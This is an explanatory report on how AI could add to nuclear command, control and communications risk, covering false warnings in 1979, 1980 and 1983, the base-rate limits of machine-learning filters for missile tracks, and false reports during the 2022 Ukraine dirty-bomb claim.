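# How AI could add to nuclear command-and-control risk: false information, over-reliance on machines and the limits of isolated networks

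## How warnings reach a nuclear decision-maker and where AI could enter

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures, sensors and links that warn a country's leaders of an attack and carry their orders to its nuclear forces. In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. Much of the public debate about artificial intelligence (AI) and nuclear weapons is about whether a machine might ever make that decision. Governments find this fairly easy to rule out, and the American and Chinese presidents did so together in November 2024. A harder problem is that AI could mislead a human who still makes the decision, by supplying false reports, misreading true ones, or helping an intruder tamper with systems that everybody assumes are isolated from other networks.

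The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that American nuclear command and control comprises 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. It also cites a projected cost of $154 billion to sustain and modernize them from 2025 through 2034. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, sort the parts into sensors, command posts, communications links and the nuclear forces themselves. The military added these parts over time rather than designing them as a whole, beginning in the 1950s with a line of Arctic radars that watched for Soviet bombers. Together they must meet two competing requirements: a president's launch order must always get through, and a weapon must never go off without one.

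Most parts of the nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) system also do ordinary military work. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) discusses this as the "entanglement problem", in which the same command posts, aircraft and decision software can serve conventional and nuclear missions. An AI tool that the Pentagon buys for a conventional war can therefore influence a nuclear decision, even if no one chose to put AI into NC3.

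### From launch to order

Early warning covers the detection of missile launches by satellite and radar, and the assessment that officers pass up to leaders. The two most important commands here are NORAD, which the United States and Canada run jointly to watch for attacks on North America, and US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is responsible for the nuclear forces and for advising the president on their use. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) gives a timeline of what each would do if Russia fired a long-range missile at the United States. Blair, a former missile launch officer, reconstructed this unofficial timeline as an outside analyst.

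| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Infrared satellites detect the missile's hot exhaust and send the data at once to warning teams at NORAD, STRATCOM and the Pentagon |
| 4 | The warning teams must report no, medium or high confidence that nuclear missiles threaten North America |
| 4 to 9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and bring advisers into a conference call |
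| 9 to 10 | STRATCOM's commander briefs the president on the threat and the response options, and makes a recommendation |
| 10 to 15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight; the teams confirm the attack and computers update the predicted targets |
| 10 to 17 | The president hears updates, deliberates and may consult others |
| 17 to 17.5 | The president names an option, and the Pentagon's war room checks the president's identity by code |
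| 18 to 20 | The war room sends the launch order |
| 20 to 27 | Crews authenticate the order and fire land-based missiles |
| 27 to 30 | The first Russian warheads explode on US territory |

Software carries out many of the steps in the first rows. According to Saltini and colleagues, processing units search the sensor data for signs of a launch, such as a strong heat signature or a ballistic path. If a reading crosses a preset threshold, the system generates an alert and classifies it automatically. Other programs calculate the trajectory, the likely point of impact and the time left, and compare the track with intelligence databases to check whether the alarm is genuine. Human operators check the output but do not have time to redo the calculations.

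The main technical safeguard is dual phenomenology, which means confirming a warning with two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles. Sunlight, for example, may cause a false detection by an infrared satellite but cannot produce a radar echo. Saltini and colleagues write that the US system triggers an alert only when at least two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. Blair's timeline seems to conflict with that, since it has the president on the line and already hearing options before the radars have detected anything. Perhaps the early conference relies on a provisional assessment, which radar data later confirm or rule out. If Blair is right about the order of events, the officers' assessment in the first ten minutes depends on the satellites and on whatever else they believe about the state of the world that day, so a warning team that has spent the week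 reading about an imminent war will judge a faint signal differently than it would in a quiet month.

About a dozen senior advisers and commanders are supposed to join the conference, but Blair notes that in exercises and real events some fail to get on the line in time, and those who do join only listen unless the president asks for their views. The president doesn't need anyone's agreement to order a launch. A Congressional Research Service primer on launch authority explains that neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order, although officers may question its legality. The president chooses from prepared war plans in a briefcase that a military aide keeps close by, and proves identity with codes on a card. The launch order is then sent in a message about half the length of a tweet. People in the chain can also make mistakes. Blair recalls an exercise in which STRATCOM mistakenly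 sent on a practice launch order as a real one.

Blair's timeline leaves the president about seven minutes to decide. In an earlier interview, BloombergQuint's *Trump and the Nuclear Football* (2017), Blair put it at no more than six, after a briefing that might last half a minute. The Congressional Research Service reports estimates of under ten minutes, while Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, arrives at two or three at best. All of these estimates start from a half-hour missile flight, but they differ in how much time they subtract for assessing the warning and getting American missiles out of their silos. A missile from a submarine near the American coast could arrive in half the time, and Blair thinks stealthy cruise missiles from such submarines would probably escape detection altogether.

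These figures assume that the president wants to launch land-based missiles before incoming warheads destroy them. The president does not have to do so and can wait, since submarines at sea may well survive an attack and bombers can take off early. Some analysts whose views the Congressional Research Service summarizes see nothing inherently dangerous in having the option to launch promptly, and think a president and advisers would be unlikely to mistake an ambiguous warning for an all-out attack. Their opponents answer that the United States received several false warnings during the Cold War, and that a president who cannot launch quickly has to wait for better information. Other crises would unfold over days or weeks, which would give leaders more time to check reports but also give others more time to mislead them.

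### Russia, China and the smaller arsenals

Less is publicly known about other countries' arrangements, and the American timelines do not carry over to them. Saltini and colleagues consider Russia's system the most similar to that of the United States, since it is a vast network dating from the Cold War, with hundreds of nodes and a single decision-maker at the top. Russia also inherited Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", a Soviet system for sending a retaliatory order even if an attack had destroyed the leadership. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms-control official, cites it in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* as evidence that worry about automated launch is not new.

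China has a much simpler system with little Cold War hardware, which, according to Saltini and colleagues, lets it adopt current technology quickly. India and Pakistan keep control in small, centralized bodies under their prime ministers, with command hubs near the political capital. Having fewer hubs reduces the number of places where an error can start, but also the number of independent places where somebody might catch it.

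### Three routes by which AI could do harm

False content can reach the people or the sensors that feed the system. AI has made it easy to produce disinformation, which is false information spread to deceive, including deepfakes, which are realistic video, images or audio of events that never happened. This material can enter through open sources, which Cortino and Murphy list among the inputs to what the Pentagon calls situation monitoring, along with sensor data, commanders' assessments and classified intelligence. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, gives the examples of a fabricated recording of a leader making a threat and a stream of tailored messages that distorts warning indicators, public feeling or even the military's internal communications. STRATCOM's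 current commander, Admiral Richard Correll, warned more generally in Breaking Defense's *‘No such thing as a regional conflict anymore,’ STRATCOM chief says* (2026) that controlling information may come to matter as much as controlling physical terrain.

A fake video can change how seriously officers take a radar track that has an innocent cause, though it cannot create the track itself. Sensors can also be deceived, and Cortino and Murphy warn that AI could disrupt the data sensors send to decision-makers, or the orders decision-makers issue, causing confusion and slow reactions.

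Software inside the system can also misread or misrank incoming information without any enemy involvement. A decision-support system is software that gathers, ranks or interprets information, or recommends an action, for a human who decides. It can do harm by calling a harmless object a missile, or by ranking a correct and important report so low that nobody reads it in time. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, distinguishes detecting a launch, at which AI may be very good, from deciding whether the launch is a threat, which depends on political and military context that the software may lack. Shanahan argues that where one model's output is the next model's input, a small mistake in an obscure program can grow into a large one by the time it reaches a commander.

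Automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, makes this route worse. It can lead people to act on a wrong output, as when a driver follows a navigation app past a "road closed" sign, or to miss whatever the machine missed, as when a writer skips proofreading because the spell-checker flagged nothing. Shanahan expects time pressure, ambiguity and stress to strengthen the tendency. People can try to correct for it when they know a machine is involved, but Shanahan also worries that nuclear decision-makers may not know, because the AI was used several steps earlier, in an intelligence office or a conventional headquarters.

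The third danger is an intruder who alters data or software on a network that its operators believe to be isolated. Militaries protect their most sensitive computers with an air gap, which means the computers have no network connection to the outside. A USB stick brought in from outside can bridge that gap. Intruders can also get in through a supply-chain compromise, which means reaching a target through a supplier, contractor or product that it trusts. Even an isolated network needs software, updates and spare parts from outside.

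NC3 is also becoming less isolated. Cortino and Murphy report that the Pentagon is moving its nuclear communications toward "internet-like networks" and digital services, which may not have been proven in wartime conditions. Existing links already run partly over commercial infrastructure. AI can help an intruder find a way in, and an AI model inside the protected network is another piece of imported software that someone could have altered.

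Keeping a human in charge of the launch does not close any of these routes, because they all do their damage before the human decides. In Blair's timeline, the president chooses an option at minute 17. By then, software has classified the heat signature, officers have assigned a level of confidence, and a commander has condensed it all into a briefing of perhaps thirty seconds. The president can still refuse to act, and that power is valuable, but using it depends on having some reason to doubt the warning. The reassuring argument about prompt launch options was that leaders would not treat an ambiguous warning as an all-out attack. A forged report that agrees with a sensor error, or a display that shows "high confidence" where an analyst would have hesitated, removes the ambiguity on which that argument depends.

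Isabelle Williams argues in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) that if AI speeds up decisions so much that people need AI just to keep up, it is unclear how much control they still have.

### AI in and near NC3 in late 2026

Whether nuclear command already uses AI depends largely on what counts as AI. Mishra and Reiner (2025) write in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* that automation and AI have been part of nuclear operations for decades. Their main example is missile warning, where rule-based software identifies a launch and its path and passes the result to human operators for validation. This software follows instructions that engineers wrote and always gives the same output for the same input. Machine learning finds its own patterns in data, which makes its errors harder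 to foresee. NORAD has used a newer tool, Pathfinder, to merge data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture. The data was previously held in separate systems, so operators could not see it all together.

Shanahan wrote in the same month, September 2025, that there was no evidence of any nuclear state intending to integrate AI directly into NC3. This differs less from Mishra and Reiner's view than it appears to, because they count older, narrow tools as AI, while Shanahan is referring to newer kinds. Shanahan calls the arrival of this newer AI in neighboring systems "all but certain".

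Saltini and colleagues go further and think it "highly likely" that the integration of cutting-edge AI into NC3 has begun. Part of their evidence is that OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with the US nuclear weapons laboratories. This is weak evidence, because those projects involve research and assessments of models' nuclear knowledge, neither of which requires connecting a model to a warning system. STRATCOM's statements are better evidence of intent. The Pentagon's 2018 nuclear policy review did not mention AI, but by 2025 STRATCOM was telling Congress that it would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making", with a human in the loop.

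As of November 2026, according to Agahi, US early warning remains semi-automated, and people still interpret the sensor data. More ambitious plans include work on machine-learning filters for missile tracks. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has also announced technology to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss.

AI could also enter through missile defense. Space Systems Command, which buys equipment for the Space Force, maintains that the country's missile defenses and tracking satellites "must be integrated with Artificial Intelligence" to cope with fast, maneuvering weapons. It is developing orbital interceptors that could strike a missile while its engines still burn. Blair puts that phase at four to seven minutes, so such an interceptor would have to act at about the time officers were first trying to reach the president.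 Some of the radars that track missiles for defense also provide nuclear warning. Correll, in *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*, told senators that STRATCOM and Space Command were working together on the requirements of Golden Dome, the planned missile shield, including the system that integrates warnings and assesses attacks. These links put AI built for interception very close to the president's warning, but they don't prove that it will feed that warning.

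Commercial prediction software is slightly further removed from the nuclear decision-maker. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* describes Rhombus Power, a company with a $200 million Air Force contract for an AI platform for strategic decisions. One of its products made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which about 25,000 were accurate. The other 7,000 or so were wrong, an average of about 19 a day. These totals can't be used to judge how well the software predicts events as rare as preparations for a nuclear strike.

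In June, Paul Scharre and Michael Depp revisited their two-year-old article on AI and nuclear stability for War on the Rocks (2026) and said that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. They said the department was concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and had used it for intelligence and planning in the war with Iran. Nuclear work was continuing, they said, including on AI in NC3 cybersecurity. Three months later, Williams wrote for the Nuclear Threat Initiative that AI was already beginning to enter parts of the nuclear enterprise through intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting, decision support and the wider information environment.

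Both accounts include intelligence analysis, though they sound opposed. Scharre and Depp describe where the Pentagon directs its effort, while Williams describes where the results end up. An analyst who uses AI to summarize reports on an adversary's bases is doing conventional intelligence work, but the summary may still be part of what STRATCOM's commander knows when satellites detect a missile's exhaust plume.

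## False missile warnings in 1979, 1980 and 1983, and what an AI filter would change

US warning systems produced false warnings of nuclear attack in November 1979 and June 1980, and a Soviet system did so in September 1983. The causes were test data, a faulty chip and sunlight on clouds, respectively, and no intruder was involved. The officers on duty rejected all three warnings. The Pentagon now wants machine learning to sort false warnings from real ones, and these cases are a fair test of how much such software could do.

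### November 1979: a test scenario on the live screens

On November 9, 1979, the warning display at NORAD's underground command post in Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, showed Soviet missiles, 1,400 of them according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents. The same picture appeared in the Pentagon's war room and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which then ran the American bombers and land-based missiles. Ten fighters took off, and so did the plane from which the president would have directed a nuclear war, although he was not aboard.

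Odom, Brzezinski and Brown (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, gave President Jimmy Carter the official explanation that a test scenario had got into the live warning display. (Harold Brown was the defense secretary, Zbigniew Brzezinski was the national security adviser and William Odom was Brzezinski's military assistant.) NORAD's staff could not immediately tell the scenario from an attack, so they began the procedures for a mass raid. Officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed within a minute that something was wrong, because they also received data straight from the sensors. The infrared satellites were working normally and had detected no launches. The radars were also working and had detected no missiles from submarines, although the NORAD display showed more than 200 on their way. An emergency conference declared the warning false less than six minutes after it began.

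Dual phenomenology helped here because neither kind of sensor had detected an attack. But the officers discovered this only because they could bypass NORAD's computer and compare the raw readings with the picture it had supposedly made from them. With only the processed picture, they would have seen a large and convincing attack and had no way of knowing that the satellites had not detected it.

Engineers were testing software on NORAD's computers when a simulated attack moved into the regular display, and nobody could explain or later reproduce how it happened. Four months afterwards, NORAD's commander still did not know whether the cause was human error, computer error or both. National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) describes newspaper reports that somebody had loaded the wrong tape as a distortion. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing, but was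 turned down for lack of funds. After the alarm it got a separate test facility, which cost $16 million according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a review by Congress's auditors.

Brown told Carter that the people involved had behaved well and that the system corrected its errors before they could spread. This is a reasonable account, but the circumstances were favorable. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* notes that relations between Washington and Moscow were calm enough that officers doubted the warning from the start. Marshal Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet policy, wrote that false alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and worried about complacency in handling them.

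### June 1980: a chip that wrote twos

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a Senate inquiry, traced the next serious alarm to a 46-cent chip in the device that assembled NORAD's messages to the other command posts. NORAD sent these messages continuously to check that the lines were open. They had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. When the chip failed, it replaced some of the zeros with twos at random, in different places for different command posts.

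At about 2:26 a.m. Eastern time on June 3, SAC's display showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more, and the count soon jumped to 200. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. Bomber crews still ran to their aircraft and started the engines, because SAC's rules required this precaution even when the data was ambiguous. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown's memo to Carter a few days later, describes what the displays showed next. After six minutes, SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles. After twelve minutes, the Pentagon's display, until then blank, showed 200 missiles, and then 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly all landed already, which the people reading the display had reason to doubt. The emergency conference ended 32 minutes after the first false number appeared, and SAC stood its crews down a minute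 later.

Hart and Goldwater list the signs of the fault. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and the command posts were seeing different data. NORAD's screen showed no attack throughout because its data arrived by another route. This helped expose the error, but it also meant that NORAD could not see what it was sending everyone else.

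Finding the cause took longer. The same fault had already shown SAC 2,020 missiles for six seconds on May 28. After June 3 NORAD installed a program to catch any repeat. On June 6 engineers were running the system in the same configuration to try to reproduce the error when it recurred. The new program failed to stop it, and bomber crews started their engines again. That alert lasted 17 minutes. In July Brown told Carter that engineers could not make the suspect chip fail again in tests.

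Official accounts emphasize that duty officers suspected a false alarm from the beginning. Robert Gates, later CIA director and defense secretary, retold a story in which Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to strike back, and was a minute away from calling the president when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 account places the calls in November 1979, while Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, places them on June 3, 1980. The numbers fit June better, since the June figures of 2,020 and 200 add up to 2,220. The story is a secondhand memory and may be wrong in its details, but if it is roughly right, the number of missiles reached the White House well before the duty officers'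 doubts about it.

NORAD made its repairs with existing techniques. It changed the line-check messages so they no longer looked like attack warnings, added a display of its outgoing messages, and introduced error-checking codes that compared what left the system with what had gone in. SAC told its duty officers to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor feeds, under most conditions, before alerting the bombers. A White House fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) circulated also describes an open telephone line on which people at the command posts could overrule their computers.

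Hart and Goldwater wrote that "in no way" had the United States been close to unleashing nuclear war, while GAO said in 1985 congressional testimony that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both can be true, since starting a bomber's engines is a reaction but is many steps short of war. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his work, Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan argues that the outcome depended on lucky timing. If the Soviet Union had been testing missiles that night, or if the two countries had been in a crisis, officers might have gone further. Hart and Goldwater also raise the opposite worry, that controllers who were good at dismissing stray data might not recognize a real attack that began in the middle of it. Brown expressed the same fear in his memo, that repeated false alarms would cause people to ignore a true one.

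### September 1983: five launches out of the clouds

On September 26, 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in the control room for the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner that month, and relations with the United States were very bad. The computer reported the launch of an American long-range missile, then another, and eventually five in total. According to armscontrol.ru, the satellites were detecting light reflected off one cloud after another.

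Less than five minutes after the warning began, Petrov decided it was false. He reasoned that an American attack would involve many missiles, since nobody would start a nuclear war with only five. He also knew that the satellite system had flaws. Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* describes the decision as largely a guess and quotes him as having had "a funny feeling in my gut". Physics Today points out that ground radars showed nothing, but they would not have picked up real missiles until several minutes later, so they gave Petrov little evidence when he made his decision. He could relax only more than twenty minutes after deciding, when the supposed missiles had failed to arrive.

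Petrov's belief about how Americans would start a war came from outside the data. A programmer could write it into the software as a rule that five missiles are not an attack, but an enemy who learned the rule would know how many missiles to launch first.

Petrov may not have been the only obstacle to a Soviet launch, though popular accounts tend to present him that way. Peace Magazine reports that the alert had already gone automatically to the General Staff. The armscontrol.ru account describes this as possible, and adds that outsiders don't know who had authority to launch which weapons at the time. Other officers would also have had a chance to doubt the warning. It is still uncomfortable that Petrov, the first to judge it, had to decide before a second kind of sensor could help.

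### What the new software is for

Satellites produce far more false tracks than these famous cases suggest. Engineers have to make the sensors sensitive enough to detect every launch, so other hot or bright sources will look like launches too. Hart and Goldwater counted 147 conferences in eighteen months about detections that might have threatened North America, and 3,703 routine ones. Officers escalated to the next level of conference four times, but never to the highest, which brings in the president.

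Missile-warning crews have a heavier load today. According to *Inaugural "Fight Tonight" Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023), an article from the Space Force's purchasing arm, Space Force personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event. A Space Force team proposed a machine-learning filter, trained on the warning system's own logs, that classifies each track as real or false using dozens of features, such as its motion, speed and altitude. In a trial on more than 100,000 past tracks, the filter removed 80% of the false ones and none of the real ones. At that rate, about 240 false alarms would remain for every real event. Northrop Grumman developed the software for the Space-Based Infrared System, the main American missile-warning satellites, and was due to deliver it in early 2025.

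There is a good case for using AI to filter out false tracks. John Stengel, a Northrop Grumman director, told C4ISRNET in January 2024 that better sensors make the problem worse, because a more sensitive satellite detects more things that are not missiles. An officer who has dismissed a thousand false tracks this month may examine the next one less carefully. Removing the obvious ones gives people more time for the doubtful cases, and it reduces the danger that worried Brown, that people would learn to ignore alarms and then ignore a real one. Agahi adds that software could compare a suspected launch with the heat signatures of known missiles, and could monitor the sensors themselves for odd readings that point to a malfunction. Such software might have helped Petrov if its training data had included sunlit clouds.

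An AI filter on satellite tracks would not have helped with the American alarms, which began in computers downstream of the sensors. It also would not have helped on any of the four occasions when American officers called the second-level conference in 1979 and 1980. Besides the test scenario and the chip, the causes were an old rocket body falling out of orbit, which produced a false radar reading, and a Soviet training exercise in which submarines fired four missiles, one of them on an unusual path. The missiles in the exercise were real, so even a perfect filter would have passed them on, and someone would still have had to decide that they were not an attack.

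The risk also depends on whether the filter labels a doubtful track or hides it. Stengel describes software that shows the operator the track with a note that it does not look like a real missile. Sodders describes software that reduces the number of false events operators see. Hiding a track saves the operator more time than adding a note, but it also removes the evidence from the screen, so if the filter is wrong, the operator cannot know there was anything to check.

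The Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, has a more ambitious plan for combining satellite, radar and intelligence data. Its September 2026 invitation to companies, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, calls for a single picture of space and missile threats within five seconds of the data's arrival, and preferably within two. The description mentions no nuclear mission, and Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) attributes the demand mostly to the wars in Ukraine and Iran, where overworked crews had to decide quickly which missiles to target with scarce interceptors. But some of the same sensors provide missile warnings for both conventional and nuclear war.

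Some of the requirements are sensible precautions. Each output must come with a confidence score, the reasoning behind the output and a record of its data sources, and the government must be able to inspect the models and their training data. The system should also work with different amounts of human involvement, including "automated workflows", in which it passes alerts directly to other machines.

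Software that combines sensor data is useful when sensors disagree and time is short, because it can compare every feed at once while people are still telephoning each other. Whether it would have handled the 1979 false alarm correctly is disputed. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, a policy article, argues that an AI combining all the early-warning data would "almost certainly" have taken the test scenario for a real attack, because a realistic exercise contains everything the sensors would report in a real attack, and only someone who could look beyond the sensor data would have known the difference.

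This is right about an AI that receives its data from the contaminated computer. But the officers in 1979 needed only the sensors to find the error, because the sensors were detecting nothing and the display did not match. An AI with its own direct lines to the satellites and radars could have made the same comparison, probably faster. The effect of an AI filter therefore depends on where it sits in the system and whether officers keep a separate way to check the sensors. Once a fusion system is in place, a budget office might well see that separate route as an expensive duplicate and want to cut it. NORAD's request for a separate test computer was similarly rejected.

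A single fused picture would remove another clue that a warning is false. In June 1980, staff at the command posts grew suspicious partly because their screens disagreed. If one AI system supplies every screen, its mistakes will appear on all of them, with the same numbers and confidence score.

### How much an alarm should count

The value of a filter or a second sensor depends on the base rate, meaning how likely an attack was before the alarm. The following example illustrates this with invented numbers.

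Suppose that the chance of a nuclear attack on a given day is 1 in 1,000,000. A sensor detects 99% of attacks, and it raises a false alarm one day in 1,000. This sounds like a very good sensor. Over a million days, however, one should expect a single attack and about 1,000 false alarms, so when the alarm goes off, it is real only about 1 time in 1,000. In general, if *p* is the chance of attack, *d* the chance that the sensor detects an attack and *f* the chance of a false alarm on a day without one, then

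P(attack, given an alarm) = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Here *pd* is 0.00000099 and (1 − *p*)*f* is almost exactly 0.001, so the result is a little under 0.001. The table shows the effect of changing one value at a time.

| Situation | False alarms per million days | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor, no filter | 1,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| One sensor with a filter that cuts false alarms tenfold | 100 | About 1 in 100 |
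| Two independent sensors, no filter, both raising the alarm | 1 | About 1 in 2 |
| Two sensors, but the second repeats 10% of the first one's false alarms | About 100 | About 1 in 100 |
| One sensor, no filter, when the chance of attack is 1 in 1,000 | About 1,000 | About 1 in 2 |

Even after a filter cuts false alarms tenfold, about 99 in 100 alarms are still false. Adding a second sensor of the original quality and waiting for both to agree, as dual phenomenology requires, works far better because independent errors rarely coincide. If each sensor has a false alarm one day in 1,000, both have one on the same day only once in a million days. However, requiring both sensors to agree lowers the share of attacks detected from 99% to about 98%.

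All of that benefit depends on the two sensors being independent. If shared software makes the second sensor repeat 10% of the first one's false alarms, there are about 100 joint false alarms per million days instead of one, and the pair is no better than a single sensor with a filter. Even if the second sensor repeats only one in 1,000 of the first one's false alarms, the joint false alarms double, and the chance that a confirmed warning is real falls from about 1 in 2 to about 1 in 3.

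Statisticians call such errors correlated, and AI can introduce them even if nobody decides to abandon dual phenomenology. The satellites and radars may still work differently, but the same model may clean up the data from both. Even two models from different companies may share blind spots if they were trained on the same simulated attacks. An officer would still see two confirmations and might reasonably trust them as much as if they were independent.

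The last row of the table covers leaders who already believe that the chance of an attack today is 1 in 1,000, perhaps because of a real crisis or false reports of one. To them, a single unfiltered alarm from the same sensor looks as likely to be real as false. This is rational, because an alarm in a crisis really is more likely to be true, which is also why the calm of 1979 helped. But if their expectation is wrong, a better filter makes a false alarm more convincing. Under the same assumptions, leaders who put the chance of attack at 1 in 1,000 should read an alarm from the *filtered* sensor as about 91% likely to be real. If a forgery has misled them and the true chance is still 1 in a million, that alarm is only about 1% likely to be real.

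Nobody knows the daily chance of a nuclear attack, so no officer can look up how likely a warning is to signal a real one. A confidence score on a display that combines sensor data does not solve this, because a 95% chance that a track is a missile does not mean a 95% chance that it is an attack.

### Learning from attacks that have not happened

A machine-learning filter needs examples of what it should find. The Space Force sees 6,500 potential events a month, with 1,200 false alarms for each real one, which leaves five or six real events. These include tests and missiles fired in regional wars. There are no recordings of a mass nuclear attack on the United States, so the filter would have no real example of one to learn from.

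This limits testing even more than training. The trial that Sodders reports used more than 100,000 tracks, but if real and false tracks appeared in the usual proportion, only about 83 were real. Even if a filter kept all 83, it could still be one that discards up to 3.5% of real launches, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show at the same level that the rate is below 1%, the testers would need about 300 real launches without a miss, which is as many as occur in four to five years. Even those launches would not represent an attack well. A test missile typically flies alone on a known range, while an attack might involve hundreds of missiles at once, some from unfamiliar places, fired by an enemy who has studied how the satellites work and is trying to confuse them.

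Rare false alarms are also difficult to test for. The filtered sensor in the example raises a false alarm one day in 10,000. To show that a real system was at least that good, the Pentagon would have to run it with the same software for about 82 years without a false alarm. In practice the software would change constantly. Stengel says that whenever a country modifies a weapon or builds a new one, the developers have to add it to the training scenarios. Each addition produces a somewhat different filter, and the earlier test results don't fully apply to it.

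Simulation can fill some of these gaps. Engineers understand the physics of a missile's flight and exhaust well enough to generate thousands of artificial launches, from any site and against any background. They can replay known failures, such as sunlight at the angle that caused the Soviet satellites' false alarm, or a message full of random twos. They can cut off half the sensors and check whether the software's confidence falls as it should. They can also give officers practice in disagreeing with the software. The Defense Innovation Unit treats the ability to use synthetic data as a point in a company's favor, which is unsurprising given the shortage of real examples.

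But a simulation contains only what its designers thought of. They can include the cloud reflections of 1983 because those have already happened, but no simulator includes the next odd reflection or the next chip that fails in a way its maker cannot reproduce. Simulated attacks also can't show how often real ones occur. Training a model on equal numbers of attacks and false alarms, a common way to handle a rare event, produces a model that scores alarms as if half of them were real. The developer can correct the scores afterwards, but only by entering the true share of alarms that are real, which nobody knows.

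In the first of the three false alarms, in 1979, staff in Cheyenne Mountain could not tell from the display that the missiles came from a test. A model that has learned what a nuclear attack looks like from simulations should be most confident when it is given another simulation, because exercise data resembles its training examples more closely than a real attack would. The more synthetic data the Pentagon uses near its live warning systems, the more it relies on keeping the two apart, which is a strong reason to insist on the record of data sources that the Defense Innovation Unit has asked for.

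## False reports in nuclear crises: Ukraine in 2022 and India and Pakistan in 2025

The errors of 1979, 1980 and 1983 arose inside the warning systems. False reports from outside those systems can also do harm, because they can lead leaders to expect an attack, and leaders who expect one have more reason to believe an alarm, as the base-rate calculation showed. In October 2022 Russia falsely accused Ukraine of preparing a radioactive weapon, and in May 2025 India and Pakistan fought for four days while fabricated news spread on both sides. There is no public evidence that false content changed a decision about nuclear weapons in either crisis. But senior officials repeated such content, and in 2022 they originated it.

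### October 2022: a claim that Western governments did not believe

A dirty bomb is a conventional explosive packed with radioactive material, which contaminates an area without a nuclear explosion. On October 23, 2022, eight months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russian state media reported that Ukraine had almost finished building one. They claimed that Ukraine planned to set it off and accuse Russia of using a nuclear weapon. Russian defense minister Sergei Shoigu called his American, British, French and Turkish counterparts about the alleged plan the same day.

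*Six Days in October*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, follows the campaign day by day. At the time, about 25,000 Russian troops were in danger of being trapped on the west bank of the Dnipro River. On October 24 Valery Gerasimov, the chief of Russia's general staff, raised the alleged threat with the American and British military chiefs. Lieutenant General Igor Kirillov said that two Ukrainian organizations had been told to make the bomb and that the work was in its "final stage", according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Claims Ukraine in 'Final Stage' of Creating 'Dirty Bomb'* (2022). A Russian letter to the UN Security Council named two sites, which The Conversation's *What are dirty bombs and why is Russia suddenly talking about them* identifies as an ore-processing plant in the Dnipropetrovsk region and the Institute for Nuclear Research in Kyiv. The Russian defense ministry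 also said its forces were preparing to operate in radioactive contamination. Writing in *Time*, Hennigan (2022) linked this and other Russian moves that day to fresh fears of escalation in Washington.

President Vladimir Putin repeated the accusation on October 26, the day he oversaw Russia's annual nuclear exercise, and Shoigu called the Indian and Chinese defense ministers. Two days later the warnings stopped abruptly.

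The United States, Britain and France had rejected the claim almost at once. In a joint statement, they called it "transparently false" and said the world would see through any attempt to use it as a pretext for escalation. Lloyd Austin, the American defense secretary, told Shoigu much the same by telephone, according to Rappler's *Russia Ukraine crisis updates October 24 2022* (2022). They could respond quickly because they were already monitoring the situation. A senior American military official told reporters that Ukraine was not building a dirty bomb and that the United States monitored the matter "very closely on a daily basis", but did not explain how, according to The Washington Times (2022).

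Ukraine also invited inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, who had visited one of the two sites a month earlier. The inspectors found no sign of undeclared nuclear work, and Detector Media, a Ukrainian media-monitoring group, still cites their visits when the accusation resurfaces. But the agency announced its findings on November 3, six days after Russia had dropped the subject. While Russia was still making the accusation, other countries had to decide without those findings whether to believe Russia or Ukraine and its allies.

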